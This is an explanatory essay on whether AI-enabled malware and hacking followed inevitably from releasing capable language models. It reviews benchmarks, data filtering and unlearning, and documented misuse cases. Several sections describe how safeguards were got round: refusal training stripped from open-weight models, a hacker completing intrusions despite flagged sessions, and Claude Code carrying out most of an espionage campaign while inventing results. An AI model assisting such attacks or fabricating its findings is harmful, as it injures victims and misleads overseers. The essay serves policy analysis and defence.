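# Was AI-enabled malware and hacking an inevitable result of releasing capable language models?

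## What is being claimed, and the steps of the argument

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. Developers build one by feeding a huge collection of writing and code through a neural network and adjusting the network's billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. More training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. With extra software, the assistant can also work as an agent that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and tries again.

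Hacking often involves writing code, and by 2026 criminals and state hackers were using language models in their work. Some observers think this was bound to happen once models became good at programming, no matter who released which models. Others think the decisions of developers and governments determine who gets the capability, when they get it, and how much damage follows.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working way of using that flaw to gain access or cause damage. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer. The best-known kind is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it writes a fix, or patch, but many users install patches late or never. The patch gap is the time between when a patch is written and when a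 user installs it, and attackers can still use the flaw during that time. Much of the work is similar whether it is legal or criminal, because companies hire testers to break into their own systems by looking for the same flaws a criminal would.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases it. Users can reach a hosted, or closed, model only through servers run by its developer or a partner, and they never receive the weights. The developer can therefore guard against misuse with refusal training (which teaches the model to decline harmful requests), automatic classifiers that flag suspicious requests, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so anyone who has them can undo any refusal training the developer gave it. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications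 policy, noted in a report that direct access to weights lets people remove the safety features, though users of closed models sometimes get around theirs too.

### Three claims in one word

Three different things could be called inevitable here. The capability claim is that any model good enough at general coding will also be able to help with malware and attacks. The access claim is that malicious users will obtain such a model whatever any one developer does. The harm claim is that serious additional damage must follow once they have it. The damage has to be additional because people broke into hospitals and banks long before language models could write code. Policy writers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge already allow.

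The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A developer can train a model that finds software flaws better than most professionals and not release it to the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The capability then exists, but whether criminals get it depends on theft, leaks and how soon someone else develops the same capability.

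Capable models can also be widely available without causing serious harm, and several people who know the field think this describes much of the record so far. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that AI good enough for social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) has been widely available for a few years, and that attackers have not completely remade their operations around it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in the autumn of 2026, arguing that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. A month is a short time to look, since victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. After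 a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by it, but reported being "nervous" about it and doubted whether "fine" had been the right word for what was coming.

Warnings often jump from the first claim to the third. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to one such warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because it left out how the exploitation would work, how the network of hijacked machines would survive and how it would escape the police. Martin was talking about agents that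 break into systems on their own initiative rather than people misusing models, but the missing steps are the same in both cases.

### The argument as five premises

Set out in full, the case for inevitability runs like this:

1. Skill at coding brings skill at attacking.
2. The skill spreads from the first developer to others, and from them to the public.
3. Safeguards fail, or the model has none.
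4. Some of the people who can then use it will want to misuse it.
5. Defenders cannot keep up.

The capability claim is the first premise. The access claim needs the next two as well, and the harm claim needs all five.

Models have improved at coding and at attacking software together, which is some evidence that the two skills are linked. In 2026 testimony the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recalled a forecast from early 2025 about SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real software problems. Researchers expected the best score to rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading public models scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The Forum says the ability to find real vulnerabilities is also on trend. This doesn't prove that better coding causes better hacking, because developers may also have deliberately trained their models on security work.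 Lambert guessed in April 2026, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that most of the hacking skill comes from making a model superhuman at coding, but admitted to not knowing how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos. The premise would be refuted by a model that matched the best at ordinary programming but stayed poor at attack tasks even after a determined user had tried to teach it.

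The second premise could be true in several ways. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. Open-weight models get most of the attention because most 2026 estimates put them only some months behind the best closed ones, a gap known as the open-weight lag. If the lag widened for the particular skills attackers need, or if the developers of the strongest open models stopped publishing weights above some level of ability, the premise would fail or at least weaken a good deal. Access also comes in degrees. Lambert roughly estimated in April that a model of Mythos's probable size would need about a hundred high-end data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, which a ransomware gang can afford but most teenagers can't. Such estimates age quickly, though, because developers keep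 getting more ability out of smaller models.

The third premise holds if even one capable model lacks effective safeguards. If ten companies guard their models well and an equally capable eleventh model is free to download, an attacker will use the eleventh. Stephen Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had tuned them specifically to lack safeguards. Refuting the premise permanently would require showing that safeguards hold on every model above a given level of capability, including those that users run at home. Refuting it for a limited period is much easier, because it fails for as long as only hosted models are capable enough and their safeguards keep most attackers out.

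Hardly anyone disputes that some people want to misuse these models, but how much they need them is open to doubt. Saxe argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already use traditional means to get into any organisation it likes, and that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will watch and block them. If attackers with free access to capable models mostly kept to their old methods, the fourth premise would be true but would matter very little.

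People who agree about everything else disagree about the fifth premise. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, wrote in 2026 that the main limits were now checking the findings, the time of the people who maintain the software, and getting patches installed, rather than finding vulnerabilities. All three limits fall on defenders, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Saxe counters that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can examine it with AI before anyone else sees it. It would count against the premise if fixes reached most users before exploits appeared, or if total losses stayed flat while capable models spread. The number of vulnerabilities found each year doesn't settle the question by itself, because it includes flaws that defenders find and fix as well as those that criminals find.

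The harm claim needs every premise to be true, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each of the five has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. The premises aren't independent (a fast spread leaves defenders less time, for example), so the true figure could be higher, but it would still fall short of making the harm inevitable.

### Certain, likely, or a matter of time

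People also use "inevitable" in stronger and weaker senses. In the strongest sense, an inevitable outcome is certain to happen whatever anyone does. One realistic course of action that would have prevented the outcome refutes that claim, even if nobody took it.

In a weaker sense, "inevitable" means likely given the incentives. In *Lessons from the hacks*, for example, Lambert (2026) writes that the leading AI companies could control the risk better by slowing down, and the US government could by building up its own expertise, but expects neither to happen. This forecast may well be right, but it depends on choices that people could make differently, and a law or a change in what customers will pay for could change it.

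Another version of the claim is that the outcome is only a matter of time. Lambert says of the spread of hacking ability to open models that "it's when not if". Lambert argues that a ban on open models of this strength would "delay the inevitable", because someone would eventually build one and ignore the ban, and that the ban would meanwhile have weakened everyone's motive to prepare. Such a claim is hard to refute unless it comes with a date, because a year without trouble doesn't rule out trouble in the next. It also leaves open whether delay is worth having. In an April post, Lambert himself called the 6 to 18 months that open models then needed to catch up "a total blessing". Software makers can fix many flaws in that time if they know about them.

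### Who holds which position

In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI says that AI with advanced hacking skill "almost certainly will" become available worldwide. The company leaves open whether democratic countries can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders before malicious actors catch up. It adds that attackers do not need the most advanced models to do real harm.

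From this, OpenAI argues for a policy between unrestricted release and limiting such models to a few chosen organisations. It relies mainly on trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, with stricter vetting and monitoring for stronger models. OpenAI also wants to be able to respond after a launch, for instance by tightening what the model will do, cutting a user's quota or removing access, none of which it can do to a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI therefore treats worldwide availability as nearly inevitable in the long run, but the order in which people get the capability as still open. It has a commercial reason to favour this policy because it sells access to models, but the distinction between eventual availability and the order of access is still sound.

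Tom Uren, who writes the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, put the case against restriction more bluntly in June 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just issued a joint call to action, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats, though they also expected it to improve defence over time. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) understood the agencies to believe that nobody could any longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users, and he agreed. He argued that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model of Mythos's class and should put their effort into securing systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

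Uren has two main pieces of evidence. The first is an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models only a month or two older. The second is a case documented by the firm OALABS Research, in which one hacker of modest skill used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions, but the hacker still finished the work. Uren concludes that no model can distinguish authorised testing from crime without information about the user's intent, and that by June the same hacker could have carried out the attacks with an open-weight model on his own machine.

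The hacking case is strong evidence that safeguards on hosted models failed in this instance. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, since the hacker didn't use one, and extending the case to them rests on Uren's judgement. The Kimi evaluation also leaves a gap in the argument, because Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that had made Mythos alarming. So in June, "moot" was a reasonable forecast about the next few open models.

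Uren also gives a good reason to value delay, though in a different context. In the same newsletter, Uren discusses police operations against malware services, several of which returned within months. One, called Bumblebee, went down in May 2024 and was back by October. Uren still thinks the operations are worthwhile, because criminals lose time rebuilding and trust each other less afterwards. If a few months of disruption are worthwhile there, a few months of restricted access to a model may be too, even when everyone knows the restriction will end.

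The opposing view, that release decisions shape the outcome, rests on the fact that publishing weights is irreversible. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that such models may carry more risk than closed ones because they are very difficult to guard or monitor and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, argues along similar lines for a tiered approach, in which developers open up a model as far as they have demonstrated its safety. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also implies that people could act differently, since it examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an AI-enabled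 terrorist attack, whether by computer or with biological or chemical weapons.

Amodei does not want a ban on open-weight models, and he rejects barring US businesses from using Chinese ones because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He attributes the short lag partly to things that governments could change. He argues that Chinese developers need American chips and that they stay within a few months of the leaders by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he is right, the speed of the spread is partly a result of policy. Anthropic competes with these developers, and some of its critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei also concedes the main difficulty with testing before release, which is that it would have to be global to work, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to take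 part.

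## Whether skill at writing malware can be separated from skill at writing software

Nearly every operation in a piece of malware also occurs in ordinary software. A backup program reads the files on a computer, encrypts copies of them and sends the copies over a network. Ransomware reads and encrypts the same files but keeps the key from their owner. Technicians use remote-support software to control an employee's laptop, and spyware gives a criminal much the same control. A model that can write the legitimate programs therefore has most of the programming skill it would need for the criminal ones. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for a coding model, similarly notes that kernel engineers, who work on the innermost part of an operating system, may use some of the same techniques as malware authors. OpenAI did not want its safeguards to obstruct the engineers'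 work.

Looking for flaws is even harder to divide into good and bad. Defenders and attackers who suspect a vulnerability both read the code, work out what input would make the program misbehave, and try it. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker turns the misbehaviour into access. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the same improvements made it much better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Building exploits has defensive uses too. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, partly credits the model's skill at exploits for its low rate of false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

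Unlike most programmers, attackers also have to choose a victim, stay hidden, and keep an operation going, sometimes for months. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required skill at discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Discovering exploits is close to everyday bug-hunting. Automating an attack depends on carrying out a long task alone, which developers want their models to do in all kinds of work. But staying undetected has few legitimate uses outside security testing, so a model could plausibly be an excellent programmer and still be bad at it.

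Intent is another difference, but it lies with the user and, as Uren argued, a model can't read it from the request alone.

### From phishing text to breaking into a network

Language models became useful for different parts of an attack at different times. Phishing, which means tricking people with fraudulent messages, came early because it mostly requires fluent writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which 101 volunteers received emails. Messages that AI had researched and written by itself got 54% of their recipients to click the link, compared with 54% for messages by human experts and 12% for generic ones.

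The arrival of malicious code is harder to date, because models could write simple scripts for years before they could write anything a competent criminal would want. By spring 2025, OpenAI took the ability seriously enough to write a detailed malware policy, with its own training data, for the coding model codex-1.

Models were finding previously unknown flaws in real software by the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that Aardvark, the company's agent for finding vulnerabilities in code, had found new ones in open-source projects. A few months later, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of which were real according to Carlini and colleagues.

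Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found that bug and several dozen other findings took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Its users had up to $100 million in credits for searching, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same bugs on the same budget. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, after its maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools.

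The evidence of a jump is much stronger for building exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and put Mythos roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

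In the same month, a model completed an entire simulated break-in for the first time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a small company's network. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models had struggled with beginners' exercises. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish a range of this kind, though nobody was defending the network.

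### How fast the scores rose

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the player breaks into a small prepared system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on its set of these challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and estimates how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 tries, so the success rate on a single try may be lower than the score. An attacker can often retry too, but in a real network each failure risks alerting someone.

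The comparison is useful for the capability claim because GPT-5 was a general model and Codex-Max a programming specialist. OpenAI describes training Codex-Max on tasks such as proposing code changes, reviewing other people's changes and building web pages. None of these examples is a hacking exercise, although the training may have included some. Codex-Max could also work for much longer, because it condensed its earlier work whenever its context window filled up. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the rise in its cyber scores particularly to models working longer on their own. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the ability to work longer, which makes a coding agent more useful for any long job.

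Despite the 76%, OpenAI rated Codex-Max below its "High" level of cyber capability. Capture-the-flag challenges have a prepared solution, and they don't test whether a model can manage false identities, cover its tracks or adapt when a defender responds.

AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that projection.

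AISI responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

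The conditions helped the models a good deal. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. It isn't clear how much the extra access mattered, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same extra access, the range was still hard. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

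Other tests show the same trend, with more failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' attack skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 17% to 39% at the hard level, and neither model solved any at the next level, "Elite". On complete simulated attacks, in which the model has to plan and recover from its mistakes, the average rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter exercises on attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection at least once. This casts some doubt on the idea that a model good at everything else will remain unable to evade detection, though hiding in a short exercise is easier than staying hidden through a long intrusion.

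### Whether developers asked for the skill

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues write that its hacking abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". According to The Decoder, AISI also sees attack skill more broadly as increasingly a by-product of general progress. If they are right, a developer can't build a first-rate coding agent without also making it good at hacking.

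The Chinese company Z.ai also used the word "emergent" in August 2026, listing "Emergent Cyber Capability" in *GLM-5.3*, the model card for its open-weight model of the same name. The card states that this capability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large collection of text. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model and that the model picked up the skill through longer and more varied software work.

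Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* instead reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, may reconcile the two accounts. It reports that Z.ai deliberately added data and exercises that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model then improved at building exploits more than the company had intended. Calling all of the model's hacking skill emergent would be misleading, since practice at finding flaws is an obvious first step towards exploiting them.

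Z.ai's own test results help to show how closely the two skills are tied. Kimi K3 is a rival Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 72.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 76.5 |
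| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are almost equally good at programming, but GLM-5.3 built nearly twice as many exploits in six hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is only a little better at programming than Kimi K3, but it built four times as many exploits as Kimi K3. Government testers found a similar gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks in July, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

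These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the capability claim, in which attack skill simply follows from coding skill. They don't refute it, because the programming tests may be too easy to separate the best models. The four models within eight points of each other on Terminal Bench 2.1 could differ a lot on harder work, and on the newer Terminal Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. Z.ai also adjusted ExploitGym's time limits for the speed of each model it ran, which adds some uncertainty. Still, a good programming model probably becomes fairly good at triggering known flaws almost automatically, while its skill at writing exploits depends much more on how its developer trained it.

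A clean test would train two copies of one base model on the same coding tasks, add security exercises for only one of them, and compare the results. No developer is known to have published that comparison for a leading model. Without it, Anthropic's statement is credible but hard to check, because "not explicitly trained" could describe a model trained on no security exercises or one whose ordinary coding tasks included many. Developers also have some reason to say that a dangerous ability "emerged", since the word suggests that nobody decided to create it.

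Even on Anthropic's account, the claim that no developer chose the skill holds only for its first appearance. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level, at which a model can, for instance, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. It was also investing in improving its models at defensive security work, while acknowledging that defence and attack often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A developer who trains a stronger coding agent after that point may have good reasons to do so, but it is deciding to go ahead knowing roughly what hacking skill the agent will gain.

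### Whether a developer can leave the skill out

A company that wanted a model to be good at programming but bad at hacking could try to limit what the model knows about hacking. Data filtering removes documents on the subject from the training data before training begins. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses that knowledge.

Filtering has worked fairly well in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without texts related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those threats, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more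 than ten times as long as models given safeguards after their main training. However, they could still use the missing information when it was supplied, for example by a search tool, which is an important weakness.

Another method trains a model to store unwanted knowledge in a set of weights that developers can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tested it on biology knowledge. Restoring the knowledge after deletion took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard unlearning method. The model had only 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work on a leading coding model.

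The best-known result for cybersecurity comes from unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and a method for removing that knowledge from a model. The method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the security questions from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point. But the model also got worse at ordinary questions about computer security, which defenders need it to answer. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) later showed that a very small amount of further training could restore most of what the method had removed.

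More importantly, the questions tested what the model knew about security, not whether it could break into anything. Much of the danger in biology lies in specialised knowledge that appears in a limited number of texts, so a filter can remove it and leave the rest of biology mostly intact. But much of the skill in attacking software is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked. Deleting every document that teaches this would remove bug reports, patches, code reviews and a lot of code, and would probably make the model a worse programmer.

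Filtering descriptions of known vulnerabilities out of the training data wouldn't be enough either. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on unknown flaws because it couldn't have memorised them. Mythos found them by reading the code, guessing where a problem might be and running the program to check. An agent can also look up published techniques while it works, much as the filtered biology models could use whatever the researchers gave them.

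Filtering training data is also difficult to rely on because a model can learn to write exploits through practice. Software can check automatically whether a program crashes, so a developer can have a model attempt thousands of exercises and reward the successes. Experiments with living organisms are slow and expensive by comparison. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the improvement to post-training. Z.ai therefore more than doubled the model's exploit score in about two months without changing the pretraining data. Filtering that data might have made post-training slower or less effective, but nobody has shown by how much.

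Removing a model's ability to build exploits would also make it less useful to defenders, whom the companies selling these models want as customers. Without that ability, a model can't easily prove that a flaw is serious, so its users would have more false alarms to check. OpenAI says that it can't rely on restricting knowledge or on vetted access alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field.

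The more promising option is for a developer to leave security exercises out of post-training. Kimi K3's scores suggest that a model can match its rivals at programming and remain far behind them at building exploits, although its developer may not have planned it that way. The gap may not last once the weights are public, because anyone with the exercises, computing power and staff can add the missing training, as Z.ai did with its own model. Z.ai is a large laboratory with all three, and most criminal groups would find the work much harder.

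## How criminals and states have used language models

Criminals were looking for ways to use language models within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT refused many of the requests that interested them most, so a small market developed for chatbots advertised as refusing nothing. The best known was WormGPT, which went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language site where people trade hacking tools. *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's study for the security company Trend Micro, gives the price as €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000.

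WormGPT's maker was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had earlier sold software for stealing data. He told the journalist Brian Krebs that the service ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that the research collective EleutherAI had published in 2021. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the service had roughly 200 paying customers, a figure that also comes from the maker.

There is little evidence that WormGPT worked well. SlashNext, a security firm, asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive", but some readers of Krebs's article thought it was full of obvious warning signs. The maker promised forum members that WormGPT's malware would get past most antivirus programs, but this was advertising rather than a test result. He told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model, or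 from ChatGPT once a user had got round its refusals. By early August he was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, and on 8 August he stopped selling the service, blaming bad publicity.

Most of its imitators were probably not new models. Sellers on one Telegram channel offered FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT at prices from $90 a month to $200 for life, but Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that any of them worked. They suspect that these services passed customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Another, Evil-GPT, cost $10 and apparently needed an OpenAI access key to run. The security firm Sophos found members of four criminal forums and marketplaces calling ChatGPT overrated and unsuitable for writing malware, and accusing some sellers of running scams.

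Like everyone else, criminals in 2023 therefore mostly gained fluent text in languages they didn't speak and quicker help with pieces of code. Sancho and Ciancaglini conclude that ordinary ChatGPT already met most of the criminals' needs, so they had little reason to build a model of their own. Criminals were willing to misuse models from the beginning, but the models weren't yet good enough for this to matter much.

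### State hackers and the quiet year of 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft published the first detailed account of state hackers using a hosted model in February 2024. They had found five groups with accounts on OpenAI's services, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024) notes that all five used the models for help with scripts, from correcting coding errors to automating routine jobs. OpenAI closed the accounts. Neither company named a victim the groups had reached because of the model, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers little beyond what ordinary tools already offered.

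In a June 2024 paper for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Mercer and Watson reported no noticeable rise in detections of novel malware since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Sceptics often repeated this finding afterwards. Mercer and Watson took it to mean that models couldn't yet produce working malware on their own. They argued that models could not find or exploit vulnerabilities unaided, or make the trade-offs between stealth and function that good malware requires. The best malicious code was also missing from the training data, because an exploit could sell for up to $7 million and its owners had no reason to publish it.

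This was a fair description of mid-2024, but Mythos Preview's exploits have since put the reasoning out of date.

Even in 2024, the observation was weaker evidence than it looked. The security firm CrowdStrike, whose annual report Mercer and Watson relied on, had found that 75% of the intrusions it detected in 2023 involved no malware. Attackers logged in with stolen passwords, for example, or talked an employee into letting them in. A model that made phishing more convincing could have helped with many of those intrusions without adding any new malware to the count. Detection figures also don't record who or what wrote a program, so they would not have shown that a criminal used ChatGPT to finish an ordinary piece of malware faster.

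OpenAI reported three more groups in October 2024. One was Chinese and had also sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. The other two were Iranian, and one used ChatGPT to help write malware for Android phones. OpenAI banned all three groups' accounts as well, and again saw no sign that its models had given them a real breakthrough.

### From advice to attack work

In the 2025 cases, unlike earlier ones, the model carried out part of the attack. By then developers were selling coding agents, and some customers used them against other people's networks.

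Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and draft the demands. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new classifier to catch similar activity and shared technical details with other organisations. It reported no payments, so the criminal's earnings are unknown.

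The same report covers a person in Britain who used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic says the seller had only basic coding skills and thinks they could not have built the core parts without the model. Anthropic banned this account too. The number of victims is unknown because the seller's customers would have carried out any attacks.

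A month later Anthropic detected an espionage operation, which *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese government. This group also used Claude Code, against about 30 targets, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts, and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

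The espionage campaign is the most quoted case in the debate, often for the 80 to 90% figure. That figure measures how much labour the attackers saved, not whether the intrusions succeeded. Claude also hindered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output. The operation relied mostly on widely available security tools, not new malware. A well-staffed intelligence agency could have run it without a model, though it would have needed more people or more time.

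In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that contacts a language model while it is running, instead of carrying all of its instructions inside it. The most serious example was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian military intelligence group had used against Ukraine. Google called it the first malware of this type that it had seen in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's servers. Google did not say how many computers the malware had infected.

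Another program, PROMPTFLUX, called Google's Gemini. Google judged that the program's makers were still testing it and that it could not yet break into anything. The company disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it. It isn't obvious that either program gained much by calling a model. A model's developer can disable part of such malware by closing the account it depends on, but this is much harder when attackers run the model on their own machines.

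Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a long list of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a gang known for stealing large databases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that other cases in the report had ties to Iran and Yemen. Some of the operations did damage before Anthropic disrupted them.

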